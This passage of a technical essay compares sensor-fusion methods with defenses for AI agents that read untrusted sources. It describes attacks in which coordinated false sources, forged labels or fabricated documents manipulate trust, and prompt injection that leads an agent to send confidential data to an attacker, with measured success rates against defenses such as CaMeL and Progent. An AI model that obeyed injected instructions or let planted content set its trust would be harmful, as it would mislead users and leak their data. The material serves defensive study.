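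An attacker can also build a reputation on one task and use it on another. Some systems estimate an agent's ability at a task partly from its record on related tasks, which helps when data are scarce. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), an attacker used its record on easy note-taking tasks to win phone tasks that it couldn't do. Sharing records between these two kinds of task had been useful when the agents were honest. For the travel assistant, a page's accuracy about baggage rules is similarly weak evidence that nobody has altered its payment details.

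*MiniRep* (2026) reduces reliance on reputation by also examining what an agent currently proposes. Its test used groups of models solving programming problems, with attackers that alternated between honest and harmful behavior or took turns attacking. It beat the strongest alternative in five of eight conditions, tied in two and lost in one. The researchers haven't tested it against attackers with full knowledge of the models that screen the proposals. The approach also suits programs better than facts, because a reader can find a flaw in a program by examining it but can't tell that a departure time is false just by reading it.

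### Manufactured agreement

An attacker who controls several sources can make them seem reliable by having them agree. Suppose five thermometers measure the same temperature. Three are honest, with R = 12. The attacker knows the true temperature and makes the other two read exactly 4 degrees too high. The Gaussian truth model (ignoring the small constants that keep its variances above zero) starts with equal weights, so its first estimate is on average 1.6 degrees too high.

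It then finds an average squared distance of 11.2 for the honest thermometers and 7.2 for the false ones, which look more reliable because their reports don't scatter. This gives the false pair 51% of the weight instead of 40%, although they are only two of the five thermometers. As the calculation repeats, the estimate moves toward them, their distance shrinks, and their share grows to 65%, then 81%, then almost 100%. In this example, the attack works only if the lie is smaller than 6 degrees. With a larger one, the false pair starts out farther from the average than the honest thermometers and loses weight.

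RA-RAG and CrEst share this weakness, since they also infer reliability from agreement.

The compromise probability can limit this. Suppose three pages with r = 0.98 make the same yes-or-no claim, and there is a 5% chance that one person controls all three. If the pages were certain to be honest and independent, together they would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 118,000. If each had its own 5% chance of being compromised, the factor would be about 2,900. With one possible controller for all three, the factor is about 19. The ceiling of 1/q then applies to the whole group, and adding pages can't raise it. To use this result, a model has to know which pages one person could control, and the text of the pages rarely shows this.

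Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, measured how much the balance of documents matters in practice. They asked models whether various medical treatments work and supplied real or fabricated documents. On 27 general health questions, a single fabricated document reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 81.6% to 2.6%. They tested GPT-4.1 with mixtures of documents as well. The following results are for questions whose wording favored the right answer:

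| Documents supplied | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 92.5% |
| One fabricated | 1.7% |
| One fabricated, one helpful | 39.1% to 45.0%, depending on the order |
| Eight fabricated passages, two helpful | 4.35% |
| Two fabricated passages, eight helpful | 100% |
| Ten passages that a ranking program chose | 17.3% |

In the fourth row, GPT-4.1 had two helpful passages and still did much worse than with one helpful document and one fabricated document. The outcome depended on whether there was more helpful or fabricated text, and an attacker can easily produce text.

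The ranking program made the imbalance worse. The collection contained six adversarial versions of every helpful document, so adversarial documents made up about 77% of it, but they supplied about 94% of the top ten passages. Adversarial documents would usually make up a much smaller share of the open web. Accuracy was higher on questions about COVID-19, perhaps because developers had trained the models to resist misinformation about the pandemic. None of these systems calculated a reliability score, so the study shows how one-sided evidence affects the model itself, without a score that the same documents could manipulate.

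### Discrediting honest sources

Once the two false thermometers control the estimate, the method also underestimates the reliability of the genuine ones. Their readings now differ from the estimate by 4 degrees on average, so the method assigns them a variance of 12 + 4², or 28, more than twice the true value. If the attacker later introduces a new false reading, the thermometers that could counter it have almost no influence.

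An attacker can discredit a source more directly by occasionally altering its readings. Suppose someone can shift one in ten readings from the good thermometer by 20 degrees, up or down. The thermometer's average squared error rises from 4/3 to about 41. Once the filter's estimate of R reaches this value, the thermometer's gain at P = 4 falls from 0.75 to 0.09. Even if a gate keeps the altered readings out of the temperature estimate, they still lower the gain when the filter uses rejected readings to estimate R, as the filter by Bopardikar and colleagues does.

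In systems where participants rate each other, the attacker doesn't need access to the honest source. *DGTEN* (2025), which describes a method for estimating trust in networks, lists the common attacks. Malicious members can give honest ones poor ratings (bad-mouthing) or give each other good ones (good-mouthing). An on-off attacker alternates between honest and dishonest periods so that its reputation can recover, and a slow-poisoning attacker adds false ratings gradually to avoid a sudden change that would reveal the attack.

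Penalizing errors severely is a good defense against on-off attacks because a source can't quickly regain the trust it lost. But it makes bad-mouthing easier, since a few false complaints are enough to ruin an honest source's reputation. The designer has to decide which attack is more likely.

For documents, the weak point may be the reference that a system uses to check them. If the system scores news sites against an online encyclopedia, an attacker who plants a false statement in the encyclopedia lowers the score of every site that reported the matter correctly.

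### Inputs that set their own weight

All the attacks so far depend on a record of past reports. Some systems instead estimate a source's reliability from the input itself, so an attacker can set the estimate by writing the input.

The simplest way for an attacker to manipulate the reliability estimate is to forge a document's source label. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a search system that ranks documents partly by a fixed reliability value for each type of source. The system moved some adversarial documents down the ranking, but the researchers had labeled those documents as coming from unreliable types. They say the result was therefore partly a product of the design, and that documents with unknown or false source types would be a harder and more realistic test. The test used only 120 documents and ten queries.

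Confidence scores have the same problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes systems in which an AI agent chooses between other agents by their stated confidence, preferring one that reports 95% to one that reports 70%. A compromised agent can report any number. The paper also describes an attack in which a low-trust agent supplies false data to a highly trusted one. Users then see the conclusion under the trusted agent's name, and the interface may hide where the data came from.

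Writing style can have a similar effect. In the health study, GPT-5 answered 43.4% of the questions correctly when given a harmful document written by a person, and 2.6% when given one that a language model had invented from the question and the wrong answer. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the invented documents were more fluent and confident. Those documents may also have addressed the question more directly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the attacker controlled the property that made the document persuasive.

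Users can also distort the reliability estimate, deliberately or not. When questions assumed the wrong answer, in some cases by attributing it to the user's doctor, GPT-4.1's accuracy without documents fell from 88.9% to 66.7%. The model could not check whether a doctor had said so.

Some attacks alter the stored record of whom to trust. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) examines an AI agent that keeps notes about its owner between sessions. An attacker who added a destination to the owner's profile could later get the agent to send confidential data there, because the agent treated the destination as approved by the owner. The researchers point out that a false fact may contradict other records, but a preference about whom to trust is subjective, so there is nothing to check it against.

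### Why an instruction is not a measurement

The weighting rule applies to false evidence but fails when an input contains an instruction. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, distinguishes documents that mislead a model with false evidence from documents that carry instructions (prompt injection).

A measurement estimates a quantity that has a true value, but an instruction to send a file to a certain address isn't true or false. It therefore has no accuracy for r to describe, and there is no prediction error to calculate. A gain of 0.1 is also meaningless, because the model can't carry out a tenth of the action.

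If the weight is interpreted as a 10% chance of obeying an instruction, an attacker who can repeat the instruction has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts, and a 90% chance in 22. Later honest readings reduce the effect of a false temperature reading, but they cannot undo the sending of a file. An instruction can also concern the weights themselves, for example by telling the model to treat a certain source as authoritative. If the model obeys, the attacker has set the gain without building a track record.

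The model can still treat an instruction on the page as evidence. A timetable page has no good reason to contain commands addressed to an AI model, so finding one should raise q for everything else on the page. The model can make this inference about the page's author without following the command, but only if the system keeps instructions separate from data.

### Modeling the attacker's strategy

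One defense against these attacks is to include the attacker in the calculation, as the formula with q does. In *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks*, Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015) derive the best rule for a center that receives yes-or-no reports from several sensors, some of them malicious. The rule averages over the possibilities that each sensor is honest or malicious, weighted by their probabilities, whereas earlier methods identified suspicious sensors and discarded their reports. Even a sensor that always reports the opposite of what it detects is informative, because the center can reverse its reports.

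The rule assumes that the center knows how likely a sensor is to be malicious and how often malicious sensors flip their reports. The table shows its error rates for ten sensors over ten decisions. In one case, each sensor is malicious with a probability of 40%. In the other, the center knows that exactly four are:

| How often malicious sensors flip a report | Each malicious with probability 40% | Exactly four malicious |
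| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 0.1% |

When the number of compromised sensors is known at the center, constant lying is the attacker's worst strategy, because it splits the sensors into two groups and the larger one can be identified as honest. Random flipping does more harm because the flipped reports contain no information to recover.

When the center doesn't know how many sensors are malicious, constant lying works very well. The error rate of 26.6% is almost exactly the probability that malicious sensors outnumber honest ones, counting half of the ties. In those cases, the reports look the same as they would if the two groups were swapped, so even the optimal rule can't identify which group is lying. The protection therefore comes from knowing that attackers are a minority, which the center can't learn from the reports alone.

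An attacker can also change strategy in response to the defense. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, Kallas (2025) models this as a game in which the attacker chooses how often to flip reports and the center chooses what flipping rate to assume. In some versions, such as one with eight malicious sensors among twenty, for any pair of fixed choices at least one side would do better by changing its own, so the solution is for both to randomize. This fits the results above, since a center that expects constant flipping will reverse the reports, and the attacker can then do better by flipping less often.

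This is difficult to apply to a deployed AI model. In the model by Abrardo and colleagues, malicious sensors flip reports at the same rate throughout, don't coordinate and don't know the true answer. A source that is accurate until the one claim that matters breaks the first assumption. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reputation models and security games for dealing with strategic participants, but says that users of these methods must check their assumptions about what the participants want, know and can do. The travel assistant can list some obvious motives, such as diverting a payment, but not everyone who might write a web page, and it can't determine how many of the pages in a search belong to the same person.

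### Cross-checking agents that see the same scene

Another reply is to test each source against others that should have observed the same thing. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, do this for cars and roadside stations that share what their laser scanners detect. Their system, MATE, keeps a probability distribution for the trustworthiness of each agent and of each object that the agents report. It repeats these steps:

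1. It lets old evidence about trust fade, since an attack can begin at any time.
2. It works out which objects each agent should be able to see, given the obstacles around it.
3. It raises its trust in an object when an agent reports it, and lowers it when an agent that should see it doesn't. Agents with more trust count for more.
4. It raises or lowers its trust in each agent according to how well the agent's reports match the trusted objects. Bad results can count for more than good ones.
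5. It multiplies the Kalman gain for each agent's reports by the agent's expected trust, raised to an adjustable power.

If that power is 1, an expected trust of 0.2 reduces an agent's gain from 0.25 to 0.05. The system also flags objects with low trust, so a phantom car doesn't have to influence later decisions.

The researchers simulated city intersections with four agents. When one agent reported cars that weren't there, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had added. When two of the four did so, it removed 76% on average. In another test, an agent concealed two real objects. This barely affected the combined picture, even without MATE, because other agents could see the objects. MATE still identified the compromised agent. In the last two tests, the attack began after two seconds, so MATE can withdraw trust that an agent has already earned.

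Trust in MATE still depends on agreement between agents, and Hallyburton and Pajic say that coordinated attackers could make a false object look real by all reporting it. The trust estimates for honest agents would then fall because those agents didn't see the object. A compromised agent might also lie about its field of view to explain why it missed an object, but the researchers didn't test this. Where only one agent covers an area, its reports can't be checked against another agent's. The researchers didn't prove that the trust estimates converge, though the estimates settled quickly in their simulations.

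The most useful idea for text is that a missing report can be evidence. If an airline has moved a flight, its own site and the airport's departure board should both show the new time. A page that announces the change while both still show the old time is less credible, even if the page has a perfect record. But a laser scanner's position and surroundings determine what it should detect, and web pages have no comparable geometry to determine what they should report. The airport may update its board late, and for many claims there is no reason to expect a second source to mention them.

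## Limits on influence that do not depend on estimated reliability

Every defense in the previous section estimates how far to trust each source, and an attacker can try to influence that estimate. Engineers who expect attacks often assume instead that a few sources are false, without knowing which, and design the system to limit the harm those sources can do, however reliable they look.

### How many false sensors an estimate can survive

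Suppose five thermometers measure a room at 20 degrees. Three are honest and read 19, 20 and 22. An attacker controls the other two. The table compares the mean of the five readings with the median, the middle reading once all five are in order:

| False readings | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 and 60 | 36.2 | 22 |
| 260 and 260 | 116.2 | 22 |
| −100 and −100 | −27.8 | 19 |

When two of the five thermometers are false, at least one honest reading lies at or above the median and at least one lies at or below it, so the attacker can't push the median outside the honest range of 19 to 22. If a third thermometer were also false and all three read 60, the median would be 60.

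A trimmed mean discards the same number of readings from each end and averages the rest. It has to discard as many from each end as could be false. Discarding one from each end in the first row would leave 20, 22 and 60, which average 34. Discarding two from each end would leave only the median, but with nine thermometers it would leave five readings to average.

Neither method uses the noise variance R, so an attacker gains nothing by looking precise. But they protect mainly against large lies. In the earlier example of manufactured agreement, where two of five thermometers read 4 degrees too high, the median would be 2.3 degrees too high on average, and the plain mean only 1.6. As the lie grows, the mean's average error stays at 40% of the lie's size, while the median's never exceeds 2.9 degrees.

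Many systems track several quantities, and some sensors measure only some of them, so counting sensors isn't enough. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, use a condition called sparse observability. A system is s-sparse observable if removing any s sensors still leaves enough to determine its full state. When s unknown sensors may report anything and the readings are otherwise noiseless, the exact state can be recovered if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

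The factor of two arises because an attacker can make compromised sensors imitate working ones. Suppose that without some 2s of the sensors, the rest can't distinguish state X from state Y, and that those 2s sensors are divided into two groups of s. If the state is X, an attacker who controls the first group can make it report what it would report in Y. If the state is Y, an attacker who controls the second group can make it report what it would report in X. Every reading is the same in both cases, so no method can be used to determine the state. This can't happen if the system is 2s-sparse observable, because two states that each fit all but s of the sensors both fit all but at most 2s of them, and those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state.

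One thermometer is enough to measure a room's temperature, so the condition requires 2s + 1 thermometers to cope with s false ones. Five, for example, can cope with two false ones. A car needs at least three position sensors to cope with one false sensor. Adding speed sensors doesn't help, because they can't detect a constant error in position.

A weaker condition is enough if the aim is only to keep the error within some finite limit. *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator* (Nakahira and Mo, 2018) proves that no estimator can guarantee such a limit unless, after any 2s sensors are removed, the rest still register every kind of error that doesn't fade by itself.

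Noise makes even honest sensors disagree slightly. To estimate a single quantity when up to s sensors may be false, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, run a separate Kalman filter for every group that leaves out s sensors. They accept a group if each member's average squared prediction error over a long window is no larger than noise would explain. Because fewer than half of the sensors are false, every group contains an honest one, whose prediction errors would expose a bad estimate. Five thermometers with up to two false ones require ten filters, but 21 thermometers with up to ten false ones require 352,716. The guarantee applies only to the average error over a long window, so one false reading at a critical moment could still do harm.

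### A claim of recovery beyond half

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, reports recovering the state even when more than half of the sensors are false. The method leaves out s + 1 sensors at a time, computes the state implied by the rest and looks for matching results. In one example, four of six sensors are false, and four readings from any one sensor are enough to determine a state. The two correct sensors could be identified because they implied the same state, while the four false ones implied four different states.

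This works only if the false sensors disagree. If two of them had implied the same false state, there would have been two matching pairs and no way to choose between them. Liu states this condition but argues that an attacker would find it very hard to make the false sensors agree, because that requires exact knowledge of the system and precise control of the false signals. Security research usually assumes the attacker has that knowledge, and with thermometers the attacker only has to choose one number. Since the result excludes attacks in which the false sensors agree, it doesn't contradict the 2s condition, which covers every possible attack. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees recovery, but that condition can't hold once half of the sensors are false.

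The method would give little protection against false web pages, whose authors can easily agree on one wrong answer.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

If all five thermometers are honest and each has a noise variance of 12, their mean has an error variance of 2.4 and their median about 3.4. Using the median loses more accuracy when the thermometers differ in quality, because it does not account for that difference.

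Methods that select a group of sensors also lose accuracy. An attacker who controls s sensors can make them useless by having them all report zero, so no method can guarantee a smaller error than the least accurate group of remaining sensors would give. Suppose the drifting room has one good thermometer and four poor ones. A Kalman filter that uses all five has an expected squared error of about 0.6. If an attacker may control up to two of them, the best possible guarantee is about 1.6, which is the error with three poor thermometers.

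Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, study the same trade-off for an attacker who can change the readings by a limited amount. For one reading of one quantity, their analysis gives

worst expected squared error = V + 2Kε × (average size of the error) + K²ε²

where V is the expected squared error without an attack, K is the gain and ε is the largest change the attacker can make. The attacker is assumed to know in which direction the estimate is already wrong, and pushes it further by Kε. For the poor thermometer with a prior variance of 4, the formula gives:

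| Largest false change | Best gain | Error without an attack | Error under the worst attack | Worst error with the usual gain of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 degrees | 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 degree | 0.16 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 degrees | 0.06 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 degrees | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Once the attacker can change the reading by more than about 2.5 degrees, the filter works best if it ignores the thermometer. Zhang and colleagues find that the trade-off is worse when the readings depend only weakly on the quantity being estimated. An accurate filter then needs a high gain, which also amplifies false signals.

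### A consistent majority of documents

There is no median of several paragraphs of text. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use a counterpart that works in these steps:

1. A language model answers the question from each retrieved document separately. The system drops documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model tests every pair of answers for contradiction.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents in which no two answers contradict each other.
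4. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results.
5. The language model answers the question again, using only the documents in that set.

In the paper's example, documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with one another, and so are documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5 in the search results. Search rank is a sign of reliability, since search engines have spent decades fighting people who try to manipulate it. But the system uses rank only to break ties, so it still rejects a false page at the top of the results when a larger set of pages contradicts it.

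The researchers prove that the chance of selecting a false document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of them are false and the contradiction test rarely errs. If the test never errs, the result holds as long as fewer than half are false, the same limit as for the median. The proof applies to large numbers of documents, so the evidence for ten documents comes from experiments. With eight honest documents, the proof requires the test to wrongly find a contradiction between two honest answers less than about 6% of the time. The model that performs the test is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, though neither figure measures this error directly.

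In the main experiment, one of ten documents contained a prompt injection that pushed the model toward a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. RobustRAG is an earlier defense that takes a majority vote over keywords:

| | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
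| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The defense barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, although it needs an extra answer for each document and a test for each pair. It did especially well on longer texts. When the models wrote short biographies, an attack on the lowest-ranked document reduced ordinary retrieval's score from 81 to 10 out of 100, but ReliabilityRAG's only from 80 to 79.

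Checking every possible set takes too long when there are many documents. For 50 documents, Shen and colleagues instead draw 20 small samples that favor high-ranked documents, answer the question from each sample and look for the largest consistent set of answers. This version still worked fairly well when 40% of the documents were false, but the false documents were the ones ranked lowest.

The limit of one fifth applies to the number of documents, and one person may own many of them. Three out of ten pages from the same owner would exceed it. Dropping pages without an answer can also raise the share of false pages. If six of ten pages are dropped because they don't mention the flight, two false pages make up half of the remaining four. A system could count one vote per owner instead of one per page, but it would need to know who controls each page.

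### Authenticated channels

Control engineers can get some of this knowledge from the cryptographic codes described earlier, which also show where a message came from. Adding a code to every message takes computing power and network capacity that small devices may lack.

Jovanov and Pajic's work on cars showed that authenticating a small share of messages can be enough to limit the error an attacker causes in a Kalman filter. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) extends the idea to estimators that look for the smallest set of compromised sensors that could explain the readings. These estimators normally rely on most sensors being uncompromised, an assumption that fails if an intruder controls the network that carries every sensor's messages. The paper shows that a stealthy attack can then cause unlimited error, in some cases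 even when the system's own errors fade. With a suitable detector, authenticating some of the sensors once in every fixed interval limits the error again, even if the attacker knows the schedule.

Occasional authentication works because physical quantities change gradually. If an authenticated reading gives the room's temperature as 20 degrees, the temperature a minute earlier can't have been 60. Most facts in documents aren't linked in this way. Confirming one flight's departure time provides little information about another's, so a travel assistant that authenticates every tenth page could still accept false information from the other nine.

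Authentication also doesn't establish that the content is accurate. A secure connection to an airline's website shows that the page came from the airline's server, but the airline may have published the wrong time, or an intruder may have changed its database. Knowing where a page came from mainly makes it harder for others to pose as the airline and lets the system count all of the airline's pages as one source.

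### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Provenance matters even more for instructions. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system's and developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any in tool outputs. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between these levels. The model's average score on 16 tests of following the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of other abilities.

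The training makes failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request, which then overrides the system's instruction. Attackers can also try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

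Other designs enforce the separation in ordinary software outside the model. The best known is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, which *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. One language model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program. A second language model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs, but can't call tools. A conventional program then carries out the plan. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against fixed rules before every tool call.

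Suppose the user asks the travel assistant to look up a flight and email the departure time to a colleague. The plan is to fetch the page, extract the time and send it to the address in the user's contacts. An instruction on the page can't add a step to this plan and can only change the extracted time. If a plan also takes the email address from a web page, a rule can block the message because of where the address came from.

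Nikolaou and colleagues propose an extension in which a value computed from several inputs gets the lowest trust level among them. In a Kalman filter, by contrast, combining two readings always gives a higher precision than either has alone. The lowest-level rule prevents an attacker from making a false value look trustworthy by passing it through a trusted component. The system also checks the whole plan before running it, so it can reject a plan that lacks a required approval without wasting any work.

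These designs protect a system's actions but not its beliefs. CaMeL treats a false departure time the same as a true one, because both are the kind of value the plan requires.

Their usefulness depends heavily on the task. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, Narisetty and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL, compared with 84% without a defense. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much text. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the model to change its plan after reading something. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks that all require this, such as purchases where the checkout page asks the user to log in first. They tested CaMeL and two more flexible designs. Progent limits which tools the model may call and updates the limits as it works, and DRIFT starts from a plan but lets a model approve departures from it. These are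 the ranges for three commercial models:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 52–60% | 12–38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7–25% | 0–2% |
| DRIFT | 30–37% | 1–3% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it couldn't follow any instructions it found during a task, even helpful ones. The models were older, but the same restriction would apply to a better model.

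The attacks in that test followed a fixed and widely known pattern. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used attacks that adapt to a defense by observing which attempts succeed. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter that tries to recognize injected text blocked all of the standard attacks, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, and 7.7% of the adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded against it. In a small test with another model, Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that a handmade attack aimed at the defense did no better.

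The risk also depends on how open-ended the user's request is. Without a defense, 87.5% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the user asked it to do whatever a document listed, compared with 64% or less for more specific requests.

All designs based on provenance depend on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these designs usually treat everything the user enters as trusted. If the user pastes in a paragraph from a web page, the system gives it the user's authority, and later checks rely on that false label.

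### When a check is worth its price

The remaining protection is to require more certainty when a mistake would cost more. Let p be the model's belief that a claim is true. Acting on the claim gains G if it is true and loses L if it is false, and doing nothing gains nothing. A check costs c and shows whether the claim is true. The expected results are:

act at once: pG − (1 − p)L

check first, and act only if the claim is true: pG − c

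Checking is better than acting at once when

(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the check prevents. Checking is also better than doing nothing if pG > c.

Suppose a check costs $5 and the assistant is 98% sure which gate a flight leaves from. A wrong answer would waste about $20 of the user's time, so a check would save only $0.40 on average. The assistant should answer without checking, and the user will see the departure board anyway.

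Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that a bank account belongs to the user's hotel. Paying a $2,000 bill on time keeps a discount worth $100, but nobody can recover a payment to the wrong account. Paying at once has an expected gain of $58, which is better than not paying, but checking first has an expected gain of $93. The assistant should skip the check only if it is more than 99.75% sure. A single source may not provide that much certainty, since when q is 1%, the 1/q ceiling means it can raise a belief from 50% to only about 99%.

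A developer can turn the formula into a fixed rule that ignores the source's record. If the rule assumes at least a 1% chance that any outside claim is false, a $5 check is worthwhile for every action that risks more than $500. The 1% is still a judgment, but no source can lower it by building a good record. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, which is safer than leaving it to models that buy useless checks and accept false search results. The rule should also limit the total amount at risk, because an attacker could otherwise request many payments of $499.

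The check has to be independent of whoever might have falsified the claim. If it detects a false claim only with probability d, the expected saving falls to d(1 − p)L. In the hotel example, a $5 check is worthwhile only if it would catch at least one in eight false account numbers. Calling a phone number listed on the same page as the account number might catch none, while calling the number on the user's original booking could catch most.

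### Weighting inside the limits

A system can still use estimated reliability if it limits how much influence any source can gain from it. For measurements, it can use a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on each side. The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as the false ones have less than half of the weight.

Suppose a system reads one good thermometer and four poor ones, and any two could be false. If weighting by precision gives the good thermometer nine times the weight of a poor one, it determines the weighted median by itself. For the median to tolerate two false thermometers, the good one and any poor one must together weigh less than the other three, so the good one must weigh less than twice as much as a poor one. This cap keeps some of the benefit of knowing which thermometer is better, and it limits how much an attacker gains by making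 a bad one look perfect.

For claims, the system can count all sources with the same owner as one and then consider how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the user asks the travel assistant to book a taxi to the airport. The airline's database, with r = 0.95, lists the departure as 6:30, but three web pages, each with r = 0.8, list it as 7:00. If these are the only two possibilities and equally likely at first, counting each page separately gives 7:00 a probability of 77%. If the three pages have the same owner and count as one source, 6:30 has a probability of 83%.

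If the assistant books for 6:30 and the flight leaves at 7:00, the user waits an extra half hour, a loss of perhaps $10. If it books for 7:00 and the flight leaves at 6:30, the user could miss the flight and lose $400. Checking the time costs $5. The assistant can book for 6:30 without checking, because the expected loss is only $1.70. To book for 7:00 without checking, it would have to be at least 98.75% sure of the later time.
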